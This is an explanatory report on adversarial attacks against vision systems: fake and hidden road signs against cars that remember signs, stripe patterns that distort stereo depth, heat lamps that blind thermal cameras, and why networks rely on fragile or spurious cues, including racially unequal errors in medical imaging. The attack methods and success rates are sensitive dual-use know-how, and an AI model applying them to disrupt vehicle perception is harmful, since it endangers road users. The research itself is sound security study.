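Memorization alone can't explain the results, because Car 1 did not remember signs and still resisted every attack, while the only car the attacks fooled did remember them. Differences between the cars' detectors must also matter, and how carefully manufacturers tune the system for each type of sign may matter too. Wang and colleagues call memorization only a potential major factor, and say they could not find the other causes without access to the software. Maps are an unlikely cause, since no map would include temporary signs on a car park roof.

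### Why faking a sign is easier than hiding one

Simple arithmetic shows how much memory can change an attacker's chances. Suppose a car has n separate opportunities to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each one with probability p, independently of the others.

A hiding attack must succeed at all n moments, so its overall chance of success is p multiplied by itself n times:

chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

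An attack that fakes a sign has to succeed only once, because the car will then remember a sign that isn't there. It fails only if it fails at every moment, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.9 and n is 10, an attack has about a 35% chance of hiding a sign and a nearly 100% chance of faking one. Even a poor attack, with a p of 0.1, has about a 65% chance of faking a sign over ten moments, but its chance of hiding one is one in ten billion.

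Wang and colleagues use a more detailed version of this calculation, in which p varies with distance. The number of moments is d/(vt), where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the time it needs to detect and store a sign. A faster car has fewer moments, so a sign is easier to hide from it. Suppose that d is 50 metres, t is one second and p is 0.9. At 5 mph the car has about 22 moments, and the chance of hiding the sign is about 10%. At 30 mph it has about four, and the chance is about 66%. By this reasoning, the slow speed in the car park may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road, at least for cars that remember signs.

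An attack can have a high average success rate across many distances and still fail at one of them. Wang and colleagues printed the Eykholt group's pattern and tested it outdoors on the detector it was designed for. It hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, and in nearly all frames from beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that remembers the signs it has detected would very probably detect the stop sign at that range. Wang and colleagues estimate that the attack's overall success rate against such a car is only 6.6% at speeds of 25 to 35 mph. They also tested all three attacks on six detectors that the attacks were not designed for. The attacks hid the sign in 39.1% of frames on average, but their estimated success rate against a car with this kind of memory was 12.6%, fairly close to the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues measured on real cars.

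The calculation can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Zhao's team designed one pattern to hide a stop sign and another to fake one. The hiding pattern did better when success was counted by frames, but the faking pattern did better when memory was included. With memory, the estimated success rates on the detector each was designed for were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking. On other detectors, they were 12.4% and 64.2%.

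All these estimates simplify by treating the moments as independent. Successive views of a sign are almost identical, and the print quality and weather stay the same throughout the approach, so a pattern that works at one moment will probably work at the next. When successes cluster like this, hiding a sign is easier than the formula implies and faking one is harder. In the extreme case, where an attack works either at every moment or at none, the chances of hiding a sign and of faking one both equal p, or 90% in the first example. The car park results are partly consistent with this clustering, because each combination either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. If each run had an independent 35% chance of success, about two-thirds of combinations would have had mixed results.

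Wang and colleagues did not try to fake signs on the four cars, so this prediction still needs a test on current products. The billboard that stopped a Tesla in 2020 is consistent with it, since the sign was visible for only an eighth of a second. Wang and colleagues also did not try to make a car mistake one sign for another, as McAfee had done. How well that works would depend on which reading the car keeps. If it keeps the first, the attack has to work from far away, but if later readings replace earlier ones, a speed limit attack has to work just before the car passes the sign.

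### Cameras that measure distance

Cars, drones and robots also use cameras to judge how far away things are. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it shifts between them. The distance to an object is inversely proportional to this shift, so nearer objects shift more.

This calculation can go wrong on a repeating pattern, because one stripe looks much like the next. Suppose an object 10 metres away shifts by 8 pixels between the two pictures. If the software matches a stripe in one picture with a neighbouring stripe in the other, it might measure a shift of 4 pixels and put the object 20 metres away, or measure 12 pixels and put it less than 7 metres away.

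In *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues used this weakness to control the distance that stereo systems measured. They reported that they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it really was to the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera. The attack also worked on another commercial camera, the Intel RealSense D435, and on several other systems, including three neural networks that estimate depth. In a driving test, half a second of the pattern triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. They tested higher speeds, up to 40 km/h, only in simulation.

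This error can also happen without an attack. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, says in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) that regularly spaced objects, such as the slats of a fence, can confuse the same calculation. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to fix it even if they think attacks are unlikely.

*DepthVanish*, a 2025 paper by other researchers, describes a related weakness. Printed patches with regular gaps between repeated textures misled an Intel RealSense camera under real-world conditions, as well as two research models.

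### Thermal cameras

Some companies, including the robotaxi company Zoox, have added thermal cameras to their vehicles. These cameras record heat instead of visible light, so they can detect a pedestrian at night or in fog. Printed colours have little effect on their images, but a heat source can disrupt the images without a driver noticing anything unusual.

One cause is how a thermal camera adjusts contrast. It has to fit a wide range of temperatures into a limited number of grey levels, often 256. Suppose the temperatures in a scene span 25 degrees and a pedestrian is 8 degrees warmer than the background. If the camera spaces the levels evenly, the pedestrian differs from the background by about 82 levels. If something very hot stretches the range to 200 degrees, the difference shrinks to about 10 levels, and the pedestrian is hard to make out. Cameras normally avoid this by spacing the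 levels unevenly, but that can fail in scenes with very varied temperatures.

In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on three commercial thermal cameras, using a heat lamp beside the road. They mounted the cameras on a car, drove towards a pedestrian at 40 km/h, and ran three object detectors on the images. With one camera, all three detectors missed the pedestrian every time. The miss rate was 93% to 100% with the second camera and 43% to 78% with the third.

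The researchers could also make detectors report obstacles that were not there. Thermal cameras recalibrate every few minutes, and heat from a shaped source during recalibration can leave a mark on later images. Detectors mistook the mark for a person even after the heat source was gone. In tests at 40 km/h, the attack worked at least 91.8% of the time with one camera, 83.6% with another and 55.1% with the third.

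The researchers measured these high rates on commercial cameras connected to detectors they had trained themselves. They did not test any manufacturer's complete driving system. In at least one night-time experiment, they adjusted a camera's contrast setting to imitate a scene with a wide range of temperatures, which made the attack easier. Combining thermal and ordinary images gave only partial protection, because a lamp-shaped "pedestrian" that was invisible to the ordinary camera could still make the combined system report a person.

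The stereo and thermal results are consistent with the low success rate of stickers on commercial cars. A sticker has to exploit what a particular detector has learned, which the attacker usually has to guess. Repeating stripes and hot lamps interfere with steps that many cameras share, before the image reaches any detector. They may therefore work on more products, but nobody has yet tested them on a range of production cars the way Wang and colleagues tested stickers.

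### Has anyone used these attacks to cause harm?

As of December 2026, investigators do not appear to have publicly traced any crash or crime to an adversarial sticker, patch or projected image. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures involving AI, lists the Tencent lane stickers, but that was a research demonstration. In 2019 Tencent Keen Security Lab published a statement from Tesla that the company had never seen a customer affected by any of the methods in the lab's report. In 2020 Nassi and colleagues knew of no phantom attacks outside research, and McAfee described its own work as "highly academic at this time".

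People have begun to try such patterns against surveillance cameras. In August 2026, the cybersecurity professional Bill Swearingen reported success with a patterned car driven past a number-plate camera, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. A projected image disappears when the projector is switched off, and a strip of tape on a sign looks like ordinary vandalism. After a crash, investigators would need a reason to suspect the sign and a recording of what the car had detected. Drivers who brake in time when their car misreads a sign may never report it.

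There are also reasons to think such attacks really are rare. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can steal the stop sign or paint over it, which also deceives human drivers and requires no knowledge of neural networks. An attacker who uses a sticker usually can't tell which car will come past, and the car park tests suggest that most patterns would fail on most models. That protection is partly accidental, since it comes from differences between products and from a memory that seems designed to help drivers. It is weakest against fake signs, which a car with a memory may need to detect only once.

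## Why do networks respond to cues that people ignore?

In 2018, a commercial image-tagging service gave the label "cow" a score of 0.99 for a photograph of a cow in an Alpine pasture. It did not identify the cow in a beach photograph, where its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "no person". For another photograph of a cow on a beach, its closest label was "mammal".

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave these examples in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, then measured the problem using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest. It misidentified the animal in 19% of new pictures from those places but in 41% of pictures from nine other places, even though the mix of species was similar. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to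 8% and 20%. The error rate still more than doubled in new places, so the scenery can't be the only cause. The cameras, lighting and viewing angles also differed.

The main explanation for cases like the cow is that training tends to find the easiest rule that works. The main explanations for adversarial examples are that many tiny changes add up and that images contain useful patterns too faint for people to notice.

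### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained their single-step attack with a simple sum. A linear classifier multiplies each input xᵢ, such as the brightness of a pixel, by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker can move each input by at most ε. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker reduces every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. All the effects then point the same way, and the score falls by

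ε × m × n

where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If each weight is 0.01 in size and each input moves by 0.01, one pixel changes the score by only 0.0001, but all of them together change it by 1. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, people would struggle to see a change of 0.01. Whether a shift of 1 changes the label depends on the gap between the top two scores, but larger images allow larger shifts. With weights of the same size, an image of 200 by 200 pixels would allow a shift of 4.

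Random noise does far less harm because its effects mostly cancel out. If each of the 10,000 inputs moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical shift in the score is about 0.01, a hundredth of the shift the attacker causes. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise added, it still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, about the same as a network with ordinary training.

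Simple linear models have this weakness too. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks share the weakness because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

However, the sum only roughly describes deep networks. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions, and the score changes in a straight line only within each region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the attacker's direction than in a random one. The sum also doesn't explain why training would give weight to patterns that people can't see.

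### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks use these patterns because they help to predict the right label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. With two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

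useful: average of y·f(x) > 0

robust: average of the lowest possible y·f(x + δ) > 0

If y·f(x) averages 0.8 for furriness and 0.3 for a faint pixel pattern, ordinary training uses both features because both reduce the loss. An attacker who can lower either average by 0.5 could reduce furriness to 0.3, which still points to the right label, or the pixel pattern to −0.2, which points to the wrong one.

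To test whether real images contain such fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looked mislabelled. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered a picture of a dog, for example, slightly until an existing network labelled it "cat", then filed it under "cat", though it still looked like a dog to a person. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

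In one version they chose each new label at random. In another they followed a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a "cat" and every cat a "ship". They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with fewer categories. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with the right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
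| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule results are the strongest evidence, because a network that had learned from the visible animals would label every real dog "cat" and score close to zero. The new network must have learned from the faint alterations, and what it learned also worked on ordinary photographs.

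Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, remaking the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy even under attack, so the data alone can affect how vulnerable a network is. Fragile features could also explain transfer attacks, since networks that learn from similar data should pick up similar patterns. When the researchers trained five network designs on the mislabelled images, the designs that learned more from them were also more vulnerable to transfer attacks.

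Critics questioned how much fragile features explain. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use them, and networks trained on these examples could not learn to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say only that fragile features are one cause of adversarial examples. Gabriel Goh found that traces of robust features had leaked into the images with random labels and could account for a small part of the accuracy of networks trained on them. That objection is weak for the images labeled by a fixed rule, because their robust features point to the wrong label.

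*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns are useful in general. According to a summary in *Natural Jammers* (2026), it argues that they help only when a network learns from labelled images, so they are closer to shortcuts. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use predictive features from attacks that use "adversarial bugs", irregular blind spots in one particular model. If both kinds exist, Ilyas and Nakkiran may each be right about different attacks.

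Fragile features can also cause errors without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* identifies unaltered test photographs on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the difference to fragile features that mislead the ordinary networks. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) finds fragile features throughout medical images.

### Overlapping features inside the network

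*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that adversarial examples arise because networks represent more features than they have room for. For example, the classifier ResNet-18 scores 1,000 ImageNet categories using a list of 512 numbers. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. With more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

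An ordinary image activates few features at once, which keeps the interference small. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features so that their effects add up. Suppose 50 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with "cat", and the attacker raises each by 0.2. Each adds only 0.02 to "cat", but together they add 1. Goodfellow's sum works the same way, but here the small effects come from features inside the network as well as from pixels. Gorton and Lewis think this could also explain the mislabelled images. The alterations would look like noise because they combine many unrelated features, but a new network could learn from them because those features are useful.

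In experiments on small artificial networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 numbers, networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence from ResNet-18 is indirect, because the researchers had no way to control superposition in a real network. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that the share of attacks that transferred between artificial networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that other causes exist.

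A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) generated images that a network labelled "cat" with a score above 0.9, most of which look like noise to people. These images varied in about 3,060 dimensions, whereas real photographs of cats varied in about 10. The region that the network labels "cat" fills so much of the space that almost any picture of a dog or an aeroplane lies close to it.

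Across 18 networks, the regions for "cat" and other categories had fewer dimensions in the more robust networks, but even the most robust averaged about 250 dimensions. The comparison with people probably exaggerates the gap, because it counts only natural photographs, whereas people also recognise cats in drawings and distorted pictures.

### Shortcuts and the Waterbirds example

None of this explains the cow on the beach, since people can see grass. In their 2020 review of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training images and on new images from the same distribution, but fails when the distribution changes. The intended rule works in all three cases. A network can learn a shortcut because training can use any feature that separates the labels and ignore the rest of what defines an object.

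The Waterbirds dataset, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, shows how a shortcut can score well. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures of each, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A rule that uses only the background gets 1,900 of the 2,000 pictures right, or 95%, but it gets all 100 pictures of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water wrong. A rule that uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time on either background has a lower overall accuracy, so a developer who compares overall accuracy would choose the background rule.

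Worst-group accuracy exposes the problem. To calculate it, the tester divides the pictures into four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background, measures accuracy in each, and reports the lowest. On this measure, the background rule scores 0% and the bird rule scores 90%.

Real networks fall between these extremes. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that combines bird photographs with new backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. After full training, ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. It classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, but did not learn a rule that worked reliably on new exceptions.

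### Simple features first

Sagawa and colleagues also stopped training early. The network then scored 93.8% on average but only 6.7% on its worst group, close to the 95% and 0% it would have scored by using only the background. This suggests that the network learned the background before the bird.

Experiments with artificial data show the same preference more clearly. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes tasks in which several features predict the label, one using a single cut-off and the others using several. After training, the networks did no better than chance when the researchers scrambled the simple feature, but still separated the labels perfectly when they scrambled all the complex features instead.

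Networks prefer easy features less strongly when a harder feature is more predictive. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), an easy feature had a predictivity of 0.65 and a harder one 0.9. The network learned the easy feature first and relied on it less as it learned the harder one, but never stopped using it entirely. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests that easy features dominate partly because networks learn them sooner, and partly because a network can represent a harder feature in more ways.

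Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the length of the list of its exceptions. Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits of information to describe, a perfect bird rule takes 2,000, and each exception takes 10. With 1,000 pictures, the background rule has 50 exceptions and needs 600 bits in total, fewer than the bird rule. With 10,000 pictures, it has 500 exceptions and needs 5,100 bits, so the bird rule is shorter. In their experiments, networks switched between features in roughly the order this theory predicts. More data can therefore rule out a simple shortcut, but only if the data include exceptions. Marty and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a smaller dataset keeps a network from learning a complicated but unreliable cue.

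A preference for simple rules isn't a defect in itself. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that networks have this preference even before training, and researchers often credit it with helping networks handle new data. The preference can also be changed. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing the non-linear function inside a network could steer it towards either of two cues, but this did not eliminate shortcuts.

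Much of this evidence comes from artificial or partly artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier researchers used such data because they lacked a general definition of a feature. Without one, it is hard to say in advance whether grass is a simpler feature than a cow, so the theory is easier to use for explaining failures than for predicting them.

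### Texture or shape?

Texture is the best-known example of a cue that networks favour and people don't. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The network ResNet-50 labelled that image "Indian elephant". Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers and 22.1% of ResNet-50's matched the shape.

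Geirhos and Michaelis's team suspected that a network can do well on ImageNet without recognising whole shapes. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. The team repainted the training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. After ResNet-50 was trained on these images, its answers matched the shape 81% of the time. Its design had not changed, which suggests that much of the preference for texture came from the data.

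Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found flaws in the original test. The textures also contained colour and pieces of shape, and they covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They smoothed away texture, or cut pictures into squares and shuffled them. Shuffling nine large squares disrupts the overall shape, and shuffling 36 small ones also disrupts local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

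| | Texture smoothed | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, which learned from captioned images | 95% | 96% | 76% |

They conclude that older networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. But the smoothing removed only about half of the texture by their own measures, so the 80% figure may understate how much ResNet-50 uses texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges that could cause a network to make errors. The two experiments gave conflicting results about texture, but both suggest that older networks relied more than people do on small details.

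Choosing shape in a conflict test doesn't prove that a network recognises shapes as people do. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks trained on repainted images did well on the test but were poor at finding abstract shapes within natural scenes. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) adds that the test's score ignores overall accuracy, so a network can score highly by recognising a few shapes and giving nonsense answers to the other images.

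### Is the data or the learning method at fault?

All these explanations assume that ordinary training rewards the right label regardless of the feature that produced it, but researchers disagree about where the fault lies. Ilyas and colleagues emphasise the data. Fragile features do predict the label, so ordinary training doesn't favour ears or a tail over an equally predictive pattern that people can't see. The simplicity experiments instead suggest that the learning method is at fault, because the networks ignored useful features that were present in the data. Ilyas and colleagues also expect a classifier to use any feature that helps, whereas in the strongest simplicity results, networks used only the easiest ones. The Waterbirds network did neither, since it learned something about the birds but still relied heavily on the background.

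Why networks respond to these cues depends partly on whether the training data contain exceptions. If every cow in the training pictures stood on grass, the label "cow" would fit the grass as well as the animal, and a learning method would need something besides the labels to favor the animal. The Waterbirds dataset did contain exceptions, but the network still misclassified 40% of the images in the group where it did worst. A better learning method could make more use of the same data, and several proposed remedies try to do so.

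### Comparisons with human vision

People and animals use shortcuts too. In their 2020 review, Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. People recognise objects faster in familiar surroundings, but a missing background affects their answers much less than a network's.

Newer models are often more accurate than people but make different mistakes. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared 45 models with people on tests of visual grouping, the ability to see separate elements as belonging together. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched people's errors as closely as people matched one another's. Claude Opus 4.6 matched people's errors most closely.

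On other grouping tasks, people still do much better. *GestaltBench* (2026) tested whether models that combine images and text could recognise a whole from scattered local clues. On the same 60 questions, three models scored between 18% and 30%, while people averaged 67%. Only two people answered those questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On one type of task, though, the best model scored 88% while people averaged 71%.

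## How do spurious cues produce errors that fall unequally by race?

A spurious cue can lead to racial bias in two ways. The cue may be something unrelated to the patient's body, such as the marks of a particular hospital's equipment, that appears more often in images of one racial group. Or the cue may be race itself. Networks can often detect a patient's race from an X-ray, and if the training data record a disease less often in one group, a network may miss more of the sick people in that group. Much of the evidence comes from medical imaging, where researchers have studied several such cues in detail.

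### Hospital marks in pneumonia X-rays

The pneumonia network that had learned to identify hospitals is one of these cases. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital, but 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana.

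The AUC measures a network's performance as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The network's score of 0.931 on the combined set was misleading, because it scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It did better on the combined set because it could tell the two hospitals apart. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

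Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Maps of the regions that influenced its predictions highlighted the metal tokens that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But removing the tokens would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, about 36 of them in a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

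They then tested whether differences in pneumonia rates cause the shortcut. They put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changed how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%. The table gives the AUC of a network trained on each group.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
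|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an X-ray came from predicted pneumonia more strongly, the network did better at those hospitals and worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but a shortcut would produce this pattern.

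Developing a network for a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source of the image

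Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups trained networks on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. Any feature that distinguished the collections therefore also distinguished positive from negative X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH.

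DeGrave and colleagues report that the resulting networks had an average AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same collections, but 0.76 on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the networks lost about half their advantage over guessing. Networks trained on the Spanish images did even worse elsewhere, with the AUC falling from 0.995 to 0.70. The researchers had expected better results from training on these images, which all came from one region.

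To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's score. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the edges of the picture or the markers for left and right. The researchers then swapped the markers on a positive and a negative X-ray. For the patient without COVID-19, the network's estimated probability of the disease rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. For the patient with COVID-19, the estimate fell only slightly, from nearly 100% to about 99%.

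The networks could also learn some real signs of disease. When the researchers trained a separate image generator to make negative X-rays look positive, it changed the appearance of the lungs as well as the markers and borders.

Testing a network at a new hospital may not expose a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that a network's ability to recognise a patient's sex carried over well between hospitals. If COVID-19 were more common in men at both hospitals, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test. It could use race in the same way if the disease were more common in one racial group at both hospitals.

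These COVID-19 networks probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent". There was evidence that multiple hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

Later work supports the view that the fault lay largely in how researchers assembled the data. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reported that the label could be predicted from differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a dataset built by computer scientists. It found no such differences in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though these could still contain other cues. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and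 Janizek recommend that every hospital contribute both positive and negative images, so that models can't infer the label from the hospital. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically usable COVID-19 models a year into the pandemic, and suggests that more data of the same kind may not help.

### Surgical ink beside moles

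Researchers found another shortcut in a neural network already approved as a medical device in Europe. The network estimated the probability that a mole was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test on 130 moles, 107 harmless and 23 melanomas. The researchers photographed the same moles with and without violet ink from a surgical marker on the skin, then cropped the ink out of the pictures.

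| Pictures | Harmless moles correctly identified | Melanomas correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| No ink | 84.1% | 95.7% |
| Ink | 45.8% | 100% |
| Cropped | 97.2% | 100% |

Adding ink raised false alarms from 17 to 58. The evidence that the ink caused the increase is strong, because the moles were the same and heat maps highlighted the blue markings. The likely reason is that the training pictures of melanomas contained more ink than those of harmless moles, so the network learned to treat ink as a sign of cancer. The cropped pictures gave better results than the original pictures without ink, so the surrounding skin may have contained other misleading cues.

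### How a hospital cue can create a racial gap

Tokens, markers and ink don't record a patient's race, but they can still cause unequal errors if racial groups attend different hospitals. Suppose a network uses the hospital, but not race, as evidence. As a result, it misses 10% of pneumonia cases at a hospital where the disease is common and 40% at one where it is rare, and these rates are the same for Black and white patients. If 80% of Black pneumonia patients and 20% of white ones attend the second hospital, the network misses 34% of cases among Black patients and 16% among white patients.

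A developer could close this gap by removing the hospital cue. It is harder to close if the network uses race directly, because information about race is spread throughout the picture.

### Networks can detect race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible to tell from a medical image. The networks had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, even at hospitals whose images were not used in training. Their AUCs were 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

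Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, so it isn't obvious what a network could detect in a picture of someone's lungs. They tested several explanations:

- Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the diagnoses alone with an AUC of at most 0.61.
- A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65.
- Removing information about bone density made little difference, although bone density differs on average between Black and white patients.
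- The networks still did well when all the images came from one type of equipment or one hospital.

The researchers could not identify the cue. In most cases, a ninth of an X-ray predicted race almost as well as the whole image. Some information about race remained even when they reduced an X-ray to 4 by 4 pixels. Cropping therefore can't remove race from an X-ray the way it removed ink from pictures of moles.

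However, Gichoya and colleagues note that another group reached an AUC of only 0.66 on a collection of 1,296 X-rays, possibly because of how it trained its networks. In 2022, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reported that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from another institution. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well to the other institution. The researchers concluded that the networks were inferring race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations.

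The results may differ because X-rays and heart ultrasounds contain different information. It may not matter to a patient whether a network detects race itself or characteristics correlated with it, since the network can use either as a shortcut to a diagnosis.

### How race can change a diagnosis

Suppose a disease affects 30% of group A patients and 10% of group B patients in the training data. A patient from each group has an X-ray with the same shadow, which is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it (a likelihood ratio of 4).

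To combine the two pieces of information, convert each group's rate, p, into odds, p/(1 − p), and multiply by the likelihood ratio:

group A: 0.30/0.70 × 4 = 1.71, which is a probability of 63%

group B: 0.10/0.90 × 4 = 0.44, which is a probability of 31%

If the network reports the disease whenever its estimated probability is 50% or more, it flags the patient from group A and misses the patient from group B. Reaching 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.3 for a patient from group A and 9 for a patient from group B. The network will therefore tend to miss a larger share of the sick people in group B and raise fewer false alarms among the healthy people in that group.

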